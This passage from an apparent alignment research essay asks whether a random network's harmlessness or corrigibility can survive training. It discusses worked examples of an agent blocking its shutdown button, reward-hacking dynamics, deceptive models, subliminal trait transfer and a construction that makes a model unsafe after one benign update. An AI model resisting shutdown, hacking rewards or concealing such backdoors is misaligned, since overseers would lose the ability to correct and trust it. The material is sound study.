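Other definitions of corrigibility also require abilities that a random network lacks. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. A random network exerts no influence, but it can't follow instructions. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, calls an agent corrigible if it cautiously treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on empowering its principal, the person it serves, to fix its mistakes. A random network has no view of itself and doesn't empower anyone.

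### Corrigibility as a property of goals

The 2015 paper also approaches the problem through incentives. It considers an agent that maximizes a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score, and lists five requirements for U. U must reward shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button, and must not reward preventing or causing the press. It must reward building other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it must reward the agent for pursuing its ordinary task.

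These requirements are difficult to satisfy together, as a small example shows. Suppose that an agent can earn 10 points from its task if nobody presses the button, that the chance of a press is 50 percent, and that shutting down earns c points. The agent can also spend 1 point on interfering with the button. Blocking it reduces the chance of a press to 10 percent, and provoking the programmers raises it to 90 percent. The expected scores are:

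- Do the task normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c
- Block the button: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c
- Provoke a press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c

The agent does best by blocking the button if c is below 7.75, and by provoking a press if c is above 10.25. When c is 10, the amount the task would earn, the normal action scores 10, blocking 9.1 and provoking 9.9, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

A random network that picks evenly among the three actions will interfere two thirds of the time, whatever the value of c. It has no incentive to stay on, but it still blocks its own off switch in a third of cases. "It does not resist shutdown" is therefore true of a random network only if its outputs can't reach the switch. Whether the network is harmless also depends on what its outputs are connected to.

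Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, formally defines a corrigible goal. A goal G consists of a reward function R and a discount factor γ. It is corrigible if, in every situation, the set of best actions for G would stay the same if legitimate requests to change the goal had no effect on it. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by acting to protect the goal from change.

Hudson then shows how to convert an ordinary goal into a corrigible one. The agent receives an imaginary option to reject changes without penalty. The reward for each action is what it would have been under the original goal if the agent had used that option, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts changes. The new goal has γ = 0.

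For example, an agent might earn 10 points by finishing a task, but a person will stop it unless it first unplugs its off switch. Unplugging the switch deducts 1 point, leaving 9. Suppose the bonus for accepting changes is 0.1.

| Action | Score under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject changes | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept changes | 0 | 10.1 |
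| Unplug the switch, reject changes | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept changes | 9 | 9.1 |

The best action is now to do the task and accept changes, so the person can stop the agent. In the 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, language models prompted with such goals accepted shutdown and goal changes while writing code, and still performed well when nobody intervened.

This approach seems more promising for a capable agent than relying on inability. But it can't classify a random network until someone decides what the network's goal is.

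### The basin of attraction

Christiano's argument for a basin of attraction begins with the fact that agents generally prefer to build agents that share their preferences. If an agent has a slightly wrong version of its overseer's preferences, it will tend to pass the error on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows the overseer would want the next version to approximate them better, so it helps correct the error. Many slightly different starting points therefore lead to similar results.

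Suppose an agent's preferences are 1 unit away from the overseer's, and each new version introduces an error of 0.1 units, always in the same direction. If every version passes its preferences on, the distance after 100 versions is 11 units. If every version instead helps remove half the distance it inherited, the distance settles at 0.2 units, because half of 0.2 plus the new error of 0.1 is again 0.2.

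The correction requires an agent that wants its successors to match the overseer better and can influence what they are like. A random network has no preferences and can't influence its successors. During ordinary training, even a capable network doesn't choose its successor, because the optimizer changes the weights. Such a network could still help by admitting faults or explaining its reasoning to an overseer, but a random network can't. Any correction early in training therefore has to come from the loss function, the overseer's penalty or the engineers.

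One participant in an online discussion of the basin compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. If people on the ground upload an awkward programming language, they can still replace it with a better one, as long as the probe keeps accepting uploads. The probe returns to a good design because people prefer one. Engineers can also rewrite all the weights of a random network, but only because they control the computer. The same access would let them rewrite a deceptive network if they knew they needed to.

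### Whether the basin is stable

A critic in the same discussion argued that the basin needs self-monitoring. The critic would accept that a system would become and remain corrigible if engineers had a perfect corrigibility meter and trained directly on its readings. Without such a meter, the system must monitor itself, which requires it to understand what corrigibility is, want to remain corrigible, and understand itself well enough to do so. Any of these could change as the system learns, and a change might also weaken the monitoring that was supposed to detect it.

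The critic added that a system with millions of adjustable numbers can drift in millions of ways. If it had an independent 0.999999 probability of staying stable in each of a million directions, it would have only a 37 percent chance of staying stable in all of them. A defender replied that this calculation can mislead. "1 + 1 = 2" also implies infinitely many claims, such as "1 + 1 is not 3", but a single proof covers them all. Similarly, a corrigible agent's goal of remaining corrigible might correct many kinds of drift. Another participant pointed out that learning probably moves a network in relatively few directions, so it may not need to be stable in all of them.

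The critic's main example was an AI that comes to care about its supervisor's best friend because it has learned how much the supervisor cares about her. It decides to obey every order from the supervisor except one to hurt the friend. It is then no longer fully corrigible, and it wouldn't want anyone to remove the exception. The defender answered that any goal could drift this way, even making money, so the example gives no special reason to doubt corrigibility. The critic agreed that the problem was general but said the basin is supposed to solve it.

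Another participant separated two claims that people tend to combine when they use the word "basin". The first is that a fully corrigible AI will notice and correct drift, and the second is that a partly corrigible AI will help people finish making it corrigible. The participant found the second less plausible, because a poor first definition of "do what we want" might not lead to a better one. The second claim matters more to an induction that starts with random weights, since a network must become partly corrigible before it becomes fully corrigible.

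Neither claim covers the beginning of training. A random network doesn't understand corrigibility, want it or understand itself, so it fails all three of the critic's conditions. The defender also conceded that a network won't stay corrigible if its training objective gives it no incentive to. A network that isn't corrigible yet seems even less likely to become corrigible under such an objective.

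In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen raises a different objection, about the engineers' side of the process. He imagines a company that has to build a cargo ship for the open ocean but can test it only on a lake. The tests soon reveal leaks and poor handling. Once the builders have fixed these, further tests reveal nothing new, although a storm will put much greater stress on the hull. The builders need a theory of storms to know what to strengthen. Gillen thinks that AI developers lack a comparable theory of how a system will change as it gains power, learns from its own research and reconsiders its goals. In his view, they will fix every fault they can see but miss the most important ones.

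On this account, people find it easiest to correct a network from outside when it is weakest, because a barely trained network can't hide its faults and its mistakes can be obvious. But success in correcting a network early is little evidence that correction will work later, when the network's help would matter most.

Gillen's objection applies more to Christiano's and Harms's versions of corrigibility, which rely on trial and error to improve corrigibility itself, than to the version in the 2015 paper. In the 2015 version, an AI somehow understands that it may be flawed. Its designers have to get that property right in advance but can use trial and error on everything else, so the argument doesn't require a basin around corrigibility. Harms has largely accepted Gillen's criticism, and now warns that a small change in a network's weights may cause a large change in how corrigible it is.

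Wei Dai argues in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) that a corrigible AI and its overseer together form a system whose preferences may be wrong. For instance, the overseer might put too much weight on a current ideology or avoid arguments against it. The pair would reach good values only if there were a basin of attraction around the overseer's true values as well as one around corrigibility. If the basin around the overseer's values exists, other approaches to alignment could benefit from it too, which weakens the case for preferring corrigibility. One reader thought this basin probably exists for people who are careful enough, but may be wide in some directions and very thin in others.

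At the start of training, the network can neither distort nor improve the person's judgement. If the person chose a bad training objective, the first thousand steps will follow it, and only people can notice the mistake.

### Whether random behaviour expresses a goal

Christiano's first induction was about benign agents, which optimize in accordance with our preferences. We need to know whether a random network is optimizing anything before we can say whether it is benign.

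Behaviour alone can't settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a combination of a reward function R, which says what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The result is a policy π, a rule that assigns an action to every situation, so p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. At least three simple combinations fit every policy:

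- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless of the reward.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Suppose a random network under greedy decoding answers every greeting with "lamp lamp lamp". Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows this behavior to come from a network that is indifferent to lamps, one that wants to say "lamp", or one that wants to avoid saying it and always acts against that preference. The network could also want humans to flourish but be unable to help them, or want them to suffer but be unable to hurt them.

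Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour, because the three combinations above are about as simple as any explanation of a policy can be. An explanation that matches our ordinary view of a person's wants and weaknesses is more complex, and reaching it requires assumptions that we can't get from observation. People's judgements of one another suggest that they share many of these assumptions, but we have no such shared view of what a random network wants.

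Another approach is to measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the example of a mouse that can move toward a piece of cheese or away from it. For a single decision with n options, their score is the maximum over β of the average of

ln p_β(a) + ln n,

where a is the action taken and p_β(a) is the probability that the goal-based model gave it. The number β stands for competence: zero means random choice, and higher values mean more reliable pursuit of the goal. The score is thus the advantage of the best goal-based prediction over a uniform guess. A mouse that moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores ln 2, or 0.69, which is the maximum. One that moves at random scores zero, and so does anything that can't affect the outcome.

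If a network gives every token the same probability, it scores zero for every goal. Real random networks give slightly uneven probabilities, but this makes little difference. No prediction can do better on average than the network's own probabilities, so the network's score can't exceed the gap between its entropy and the maximum entropy. In the early checkpoint from *Exemplars in Disguise*, the average gap limited the score to 1.7 percent of the maximum for any goal.

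That result assumes that the network samples its tokens. Under greedy decoding, the same weights always give the same output, so the goal "write exactly these tokens" predicts the output perfectly and gets the maximum score. The measure gives a sensible result only if we exclude goals that merely restate the behaviour, which is the kind of additional assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

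A random policy will sometimes fit an ordinary goal by luck. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) considers policies that assign one action to each situation, chosen uniformly at random. A maze with 10 squares and 4 possible moves from each has 4¹⁰ such policies, or about a million. If only one of them takes the best route to the cheese from every square, a random draw will find it about once in a million attempts. The chance falls quickly as the maze gets larger.

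But failure doesn't show that an agent has no goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent which consistently fails may lack the ability to reach its goal rather than the goal itself. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the extreme example of a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so it can't do any better than it already does. MacDermott and colleagues would give it a score of zero, which is also the highest score a stone could get.

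Rajcic and Søgaard discuss the possible remedy of measuring an agent's abilities first and then asking how fully it uses them. This could distinguish a lazy mouse from a lost one. It is less useful for a random network, which has almost no abilities, so a network with no goals would look the same as one using its abilities fully. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness measures only how well a particular model fits a system, and is not an objective quantity.

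The best evidence about a random network is how engineers made it. They drew the weights without reference to any goal, and no process selected the network for pursuing one. It is therefore reasonable to choose the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's combinations, in which the agent has no goals. The network is then neither benign nor malign, because it has no goals to compare with ours.

The result of Hudson's test also depends on which goal we use to describe the network, and the same weights fit all three of the following descriptions. If the reward is always zero, every action is equally good whether or not people can change the goal, so the goal is corrigible. If the network is rewarded only for doing what it already does and γ is zero, the goal is also corrigible, even if the network unplugs its off switch, because later events don't affect which action is best. If we instead describe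 the network as a very bad planner whose goal is to fetch coffee for years, the goal is probably incorrigible, because if someone changed it, the network would stop fetching coffee.

The table gives a verdict on each property for a random network.

| Property | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless behaviour | depends on its connections | random text rarely means anything, but most random motor commands cause movement |
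| Non-deception | has it | it has no model of its training and no knowledge to conceal |
| Honesty | does not apply | it has no beliefs for its statements to match |
| Myopia as no concern for the future | has it | it has no concern for anything |
| Myopia as a discount factor of zero | does not apply | it isn't maximizing a sum of rewards |
| Myopia as imitating HCH | lacks it | it can't predict what people would say |
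| Tolerating correction and shutdown | has it if its outputs can't reach the controls | it has no reason to resist, but random actions could block a switch |
| Not trying to manipulate its programmers | has it | it doesn't try to do anything |
| Repairing safety measures or reporting faults | lacks it | it can't recognize a fault |
| Preserving people's control | lacks it | people keep control by controlling the computer |
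| Corrigibility in Christiano's or Harms's sense | lacks it | both require active help |
| Corrigibility in Hudson's sense | does not apply | it is a property of goals, and the result depends on which goal we assign |
| A tendency to become more corrigible | lacks it | it has no preferences about its successors |
| Benign intent | does not apply | nothing in its behaviour or its origin identifies a goal |

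## What training carries over from the random starting weights

Mathematicians have proved that certain quantities keep their starting values throughout an idealized form of training, and experimenters have found that the starting weights can affect a network's behaviour long afterwards. An alignment invariant would need to combine these results by giving an exact guarantee about behaviour.

### Quantities that never change

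The idealized form of training is gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights move continuously down the gradient. The simplest example is a network with two weights, a and b, that computes f(x) = abx. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with the product ab. By the chain rule, the loss changes with a at the rate gb and with b at the rate ga, so gradient flow moves the weights at

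da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga.

The difference of their squares then changes at the rate

d(a² − b²)/dt = 2a(−gb) − 2b(−ga) = 0.

So a² − b² keeps its starting value for any data and loss. If the weights start at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, then a² − b² = 0.08. Training on data that follows y = 2x brings ab to 2, with a at about 1.428 and b at about 1.400. If the data follows y = −2x instead, ab goes to −2 and only the sign of b changes. The value is 0.08 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which rule the network learned.

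Real training takes finite steps. A step of size η changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. When we expand the squares, the new difference is

(1 − η²g²)(a² − b²).

If the loss is half the squared error on x = 1 and η is 0.01, the first step toward ab = 2 shrinks the difference by 0.04 percent, and the whole run shrinks it by about 3 percent, to 0.078. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) notes that conservation is only approximate whenever training uses finite steps or random batches of data.

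Larger networks have similar laws. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) studies networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones. Doubling all the weights into a hidden unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. The paper proves that, for every hidden unit, gradient flow preserves the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Random initialization usually makes the layers' weights similar in overall size, and this law keeps them similar, which helps to explain why training converges.

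*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends the theory to transformers and gives every conservation law of a single attention layer with one head. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) does the same for layers with several heads. Each head has query, key, value and output weight matrices (Q, K, V and O). Without position encodings, the conserved quantities are QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO. For a head with 64 dimensions in a model of width 768, these contain 4,160 distinct numbers, while the head has 196,608 weights.

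Other parts of a transformer preserve much less. Tran and colleagues proved that feedforward layers with GELU or SiLU activations, which are smooth alternatives to ReLU, have no conservation laws except constants. Layers with SwiGLU, a design common in recent language models, have one conservation law for each hidden unit.

These laws resemble Noether's theorem in physics, which derives a conserved quantity from every continuous symmetry, but here not every symmetry produces one. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the example of a network that multiplies its input by two 2 × 2 matrices in turn. There are four independent ways to change the weights continuously without changing the function, but only three independent conserved quantities, because the fourth change, a rotation, doesn't produce one.

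### Why no conservation law concerns behaviour

Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2023 that a smooth quantity h stays constant for every dataset only if its gradient is at right angles to every direction in which some training example could push the weights. This implies that none of these conservation laws could describe the network's behaviour.

Suppose h is the probability that a network answers a shutdown request with "yes". Training on that request with "yes" as the correct answer would push the weights in the direction that raises h fastest. So h can stay constant whatever the training data only if its gradient is zero, which means that small changes in the weights never affect it. The same reasoning applies to any smooth measure of a network's outputs.

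A safety invariant can allow a quantity to vary within a bound. For example, it would be enough for the probability of "yes" to stay above 99 percent. But if the training data can be anything, this weaker invariant fails too, because examples with "no" as the correct answer would push the probability below 99 percent.

The architecture and gradient descent alone can't guarantee that a training step preserves a behaviour, unless no setting of the weights could change it. For any other behaviour, the inductive step also has to restrict the data or the loss, as Hubinger's scheme does by adding the overseer's judgement to the loss.

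### Guarantees that hold for every setting of the weights

Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, prove a guarantee of this kind. Their layer models competition for a fixed supply, such as small RNA molecules that bind to many sites in a cell. (The "conservation law" in the title refers to this supply, not to anything that stays constant during training.) Let M be the total supply, xⱼ the abundance of consumer j, and Kⱼ a positive number that is higher when the consumer binds more weakly. The layer finds the free supply f that solves

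M = f + Σ xⱼ f/(Kⱼ + f),

and the fraction of consumer j that is occupied is f/(Kⱼ + f).

For example, suppose M is 10 and the only consumer has an abundance of 10 and a K of 5. The free supply is then 5, and half of the consumer is occupied. Adding a second, identical consumer reduces the free supply to 2.8 and the occupied fraction to 36 percent. Other positive values of K give different numbers, but adding a competitor never increases another consumer's occupied fraction. The layer is therefore monotone, meaning that raising this input can move the output in only one direction.

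A small neural network learns the values of K from data, and its last operation forces them to be positive. This is the only condition the learned part must meet for monotonicity, so monotonicity holds for any weights. Khodagholi and colleagues conclude that it holds at every step of training under any optimizer, loss or dataset. They recorded the certificate at each of 300 training steps, and it never came close to failing.

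Every network of this design has the property, including the random network and the network after each training step, so this guarantee doesn't need a base case. The property is not vacuous at the start, because consumers already compete when the values of K are random.

Engineers can obtain some safety properties in the same way. If software restricts a model to 20 commands and none of them deletes the database, the model can't issue a deletion command, whatever its weights are. But the engineers have to anticipate the dangerous command, and a capable model might do the same damage by combining permitted ones.

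No comparable guarantee seems to exist for corrigibility. Monotonicity is defined by the sign of a derivative, so a mathematician can check it from the layer's equations. Corrigibility depends on how a system's outputs affect people and machines, and researchers still disagree about its definition.

A more basic obstacle is that general-purpose networks can express incorrigible behaviour as well as corrigible behaviour. An honest report of a fault and a misleading one are both strings of tokens, and a large language model could produce either, depending on its weights. To guarantee corrigibility for every setting of the weights, engineers would need an architecture that can't express incorrigible behaviour but can still do useful work. Khodagholi and colleagues' restricted layer predicted the effects of RNA about as accurately as an ordinary network of the same size, but both predicted poorly,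 and the task was very narrow.

Alex Cloud, who studies what AI models learn from one another's outputs, told *Scientific American* that today's way of training models rests on a premise that "does not really admit safety guarantees".

### Subliminal learning

Cloud's own research gives some of the clearest evidence that starting weights can affect behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a language model (the teacher) a trait, such as a fondness for an animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the trait and trained a second model (the student) on the numbers. The student often acquired the teacher's trait.

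A network with one adjustable weight, w, can show how a student picks up a task from a teacher's unrelated output. Suppose the network's task output is 2w and its unrelated output is 0.5w. Training on the task moves the teacher's w from 1 to 1.4, which raises its task output from 2 to 2.8 and its unrelated output from 0.5 to 0.7. A student that also starts at w = 1 then learns only to produce 0.7 as its unrelated output. This moves its w to 1.4, so its task output also rises to 2.8.

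Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem about a single small step. Its core is a short calculation. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of sensitivities of the outputs to the weights at the shared start. The teacher's outputs have shifted by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step toward these outputs, with half the squared error as the loss, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

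Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student in a direction that agrees with the teacher's change, or at worst at right angles to it. The argument needs a shared start because J must be the same for both networks, and because their outputs must have been identical before the teacher's training.

Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network that reads handwritten digits. According to Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, it worked as follows:

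1. The network has outputs for the digits and some auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning.
2. The teacher learns to classify digits, and nobody trains its auxiliary outputs.
3. The student receives images of random noise and learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on them.
4. The student then classifies real digits, which it has never seen.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. A student with the teacher's starting weights classified 75.16 percent of the digits correctly, while a student with different starting weights classified 9.52 percent correctly, about the same as guessing.

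The single-step theorem doesn't fully explain this result, because both networks train for many steps and J changes during training. Li and colleagues argue that each of the student's steps still contains a part that points in the right direction, while the other parts act like noise and tend to cancel out. In their measurements, the student's steps were noisy but mostly improved its digit classification when the two networks had the same starting weights. With different starting weights, the average improvement was close to zero.

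### How much of the start the networks must share

Brockers and colleagues found that the digit experiment doesn't require the two networks to share all their starting weights. They gave the student new random weights in both hidden layers but kept the output layers the same. With enough auxiliary outputs, the student still learned to classify digits. It also learned to some extent when it had a different number of layers or was a convolutional network, which is designed for images. When the student instead had new random weights in the layer that produces the digit outputs, its accuracy fell to chance.

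The one-weight network shows why. If a student's unrelated output is 0.5w, learning to produce 0.7 moves w to 1.4, even if w starts at 3. Its task output then becomes 2.8, like the teacher's. But if the student's unrelated output is −0.5w, learning to produce 0.7 moves w to −1.4, and its task output becomes −2.8. For the student to learn the teacher's task this way, both networks must share the random numbers in their output layers.

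For language models, "shared initialization" usually means that the teacher and the student begin as copies of a model already trained on a huge amount of text, so they share what it learned as well as its original random weights. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher learned to count letters and then answered unrelated questions. Training on these answers made a copy of the teacher's original model better at counting letters. A student from another model family scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a control. This result can't separate the effect of the random weights from the effect of later training.

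Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did separate them, using Pythia models with 160 million weights and OLMo models with about a billion. Some teacher-student pairs had the same random starting weights but learned from different data, or from the same data in a different order. Each teacher acquired a preference for an animal and wrote number sequences, and the student trained on those numbers. Tang and colleagues counted the runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control. The table gives the share of such runs and, among them, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points.

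| What teacher and student share | Pythia: share of runs | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: share of runs | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and pretraining | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

"Pretraining data" means the collection of texts for OLMo, but the order of the texts for Pythia, because all of these Pythia models learned from the same collection.

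The Pythia results suggest that random starting weights can leave a trace that survives a full training run. Two models trained separately from the same starting weights passed on preferences more readily than two that started from different weights. The OLMo results show no such advantage. In both families, some preference passed between models with different starting weights, so a common start isn't necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that a common start was necessary because a teacher writing numbers behaves much like a random network, so only a model with the same internal structure can recover the trait. Tang and colleagues' results count against a strict version of that theory.

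They also found that this kind of transfer developed during pretraining. In Pythia models, it was weak at early checkpoints and rose sharply later, even though the early teachers had already learned their preferences almost perfectly. If the random weights alone carried the effect, we would expect it to be strong at the early checkpoints too. The shared random weights probably matter in language models because they lead training to build similar structures, which then carry the preference.

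The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. They found that preferences passed to the student only when this set was certain sizes, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4 percent of the time with the system prompt from its training, but only 12.9 percent of the time with an empty one. Tang and colleagues found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. But nobody has shown how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

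In all these experiments, the trait comes from the teacher's training. The starting weights help determine what the student learns from the teacher's outputs, but they don't contain a love of owls or an ability to read digits. Subliminal learning also means that a network that starts out harmless may not stay that way, because a student could acquire a harmful trait from its teacher through numbers that look innocuous to an overseer.

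### How the starting policy shapes reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely. The research group Geodesic used toy models to study how the result depends on the starting policy, which is the model's probability of choosing each action before reinforcement learning begins.

In the toy models, each action i has an adjustable number θᵢ, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities pᵢ. If rᵢ is the reward for action i and r̄ is the current average reward, then θᵢ changes at the rate

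pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

An action therefore gains more if it is already likely. Suppose two actions earn a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. A third action earns nothing and starts at 0.7. The average reward is 0.3, so θ₁ rises at a rate of 0.14 and θ₂ at 0.07. By the time the third action's probability has fallen to 0.01, the first action's has risen to about 0.925 and the second's has fallen to about 0.065. The ratio between the first two, initially 2 to 1, is now about 14 to 1, although both actions earn the same reward. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect and proves that the ratio keeps growing.

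The effect occurs because, in this model, e^(−θ₁) − e^(−θ₂) stays constant while the two actions earn the same reward. If each θᵢ starts at ln pᵢ, the difference is 5 − 10, or −5. As θ₁ grows without limit, e^(−θ₁) approaches zero, so e^(−θ₂) must approach 5 and θ₂ levels off. Unlike a² − b² in the earlier example, this conserved quantity helps determine behaviour. However, a small bonus for the second action would make the rewards unequal, and the quantity would then change.

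Real training uses a limited number of sampled attempts, so the result depends partly on chance. In Geodesic's simulations, two equally rewarded actions started with equal probabilities, and either one could become dominant depending on which the model happened to try early. The outcomes varied more when each step used fewer samples and made larger changes.

Geodesic applies the same mathematics to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. Suppose honest attempts succeed 80 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.8, and hacking always earns 1. If the model starts with a 30 percent chance of an honest attempt and a 1 percent chance of hacking, and its other actions earn nothing, the average reward is 0.25. The honest action's θ then rises 22 times as fast as the hack's. But once the other actions have disappeared and the probabilities are 99 and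 1 percent, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts now earn less than the average, so further training makes them less likely and hacking more likely. In this analysis, a good starting policy delays hacking, but enough training always leads to it.

Another version replaces actions with motives. An aligned motive and a misaligned one produce the same behaviour in training, so they earn the same reward, but they lead to different behaviour in new situations. Whichever motive starts out stronger comes to dominate, and an observer who saw only the behaviour in training couldn't tell which one had.

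Here "starting policy" means a model that has already learned from text and had some fine-tuning. Such a model can attempt the task, and it might have motives whose strengths can be compared. Geodesic argues that developers should shape these motives before the heavy reinforcement learning begins. It adds that toy models are not proof that language models behave this way.

The argument can't simply begin at random weights. A random language model has no motives to reinforce. It will also almost never produce a meaningful sentence, so if success requires one, training will have no successes to reinforce. The random weights matter more when there are only a few possible actions. If two actions earn the same reward, the weights will usually make one slightly more likely, and training may amplify that difference until the model consistently chooses that action.

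### Influence without preservation

A random start can therefore influence the finished model without passing on its harmlessness. Suppose engineers train 100 networks with the same method and data but different seeds. All 100 are harmless before training, but afterward 90 are safe and 10 are deceptive. The starting weights influenced the outcome, but initial harmlessness can't explain the difference, because the 10 deceptive models also started out harmless.

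If all 100 finished models were safe, training might have preserved harmlessness at every step, or the method and data could have produced safe models even from harmful starting weights. To find out, the engineers would have to train some networks from harmful starting weights, such as weights with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor survived training, starting from harmless weights would matter in at least one respect, because it would avoid a fault that training doesn't remove. That result still wouldn't show that training adds no faults of its own.

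Differences between random starts could be more useful. If the 10 bad seeds shared a feature that engineers could measure before training, such as a slight initial tendency toward one of two equally rewarded actions, engineers could reject seeds with that feature. They would then be selecting on a feature that varies among harmless networks.

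## Whether harmlessness now predicts harmlessness after the next step

The simplest inductive argument starts from the one property a random network clearly has, which is that it does nothing bad. The inductive step claims that a model with no bad behaviour before a training step will have none after it. Several groups tested similar claims in 2026, and their results show that an absence of bad behaviour before training doesn't guarantee its absence afterwards. All the experiments used language models that had already learned a great deal, so they can't show that random networks are dangerous.

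### The same behaviour from different weights

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, define alignment before and after an update. Let O be a set of unacceptable pairs, each made up of an input and an output, such as a request for help with building a bomb and a set of usable instructions. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if it never produces any of these pairs:

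f_θ(x) ≠ y for every (x, y) in O.

One step of gradient descent on a set of training examples V changes the weights from θ to θ − α∇L(θ; V), where α is the step size. The model has post-update alignment if it is still statically aligned after this step, whatever the value of α. Since α can be zero, post-update alignment implies static alignment.

A random network that writes gibberish is statically aligned for any O that contains only meaningful text. But the induction also requires that, at every step, the model stay aligned after the next update, at least for the step size that training uses.

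Bakman and colleagues prove that, except in some degenerate cases, static alignment does not imply post-update alignment, whatever the choice of O and V. They also prove that no black-box test, which looks only at a model's outputs, can certify post-update alignment, even with unlimited queries.

The proof works because different weights can compute the same function. The network f(x) = abx computes f(x) = x if a and b are both 1, and also if a is 10 and b is 0.1, so no test of the outputs can distinguish the two versions. Each version is then trained for one step on the example x = 1 with a correct answer of 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. In the first version, both weights rise to 1.01 and the output rises from 1 to about 1.02. In the second, a rises to 10.001 and b to 0.2, so the output rises to about 2. If an output above 1.5 at x = 1 is unacceptable,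 the step has made only the second version unacceptable.

The quantity a² − b², which gradient flow conserves, is 0 in the first version and 99.99 in the second. It has no effect on what the network does now, but it helps determine how much the next step will change that.

For a larger network, Bakman and colleagues write one layer as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, and replace them with W₂A⁻¹ and AW₁, where A is an invertible matrix. A and its inverse cancel, so every output stays the same, but the gradients change. They choose A so that one step on V makes the model produce a particular unacceptable output.

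This construction needs spare parameters, and large networks have many. Each unacceptable output that the model is meant to produce after the update constrains A. If the hidden layer is wide enough for the number of constraints, infinitely many matrices satisfy them all. Bakman and colleagues prove that the number of unacceptable outputs this construction can hide has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters.

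The same construction should work for the function that a random network computes. Some set of weights would produce the same gibberish and then write a forbidden sentence after one step. But someone would have to choose those weights for that purpose, and it seems very unlikely that a random draw would produce them. The theorem therefore undermines an argument based on the random network's outputs, but not one based on how engineers drew its weights.

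### One ordinary update to a language model

Bakman and colleagues also deliberately built fragile language models, starting from Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Their loss has two main parts. The first rewards good behaviour at the model's current weights. The second rewards bad behaviour at the weights the model would have after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers.

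The table gives results for Llama. AdvBench is a set of about 500 harmful instructions, and TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions. The last column gives the model's score on facts about invented authors that it was supposed to have forgotten.

| Model and update | Safe responses on AdvBench | Correct on TriviaQA | Score on forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before any update | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
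| Original, after one step on Alpaca | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Fragile, before any update | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fragile, after one step on Alpaca | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Fragile, after one step on Dolly | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Fragile, after one step on GSM8K | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

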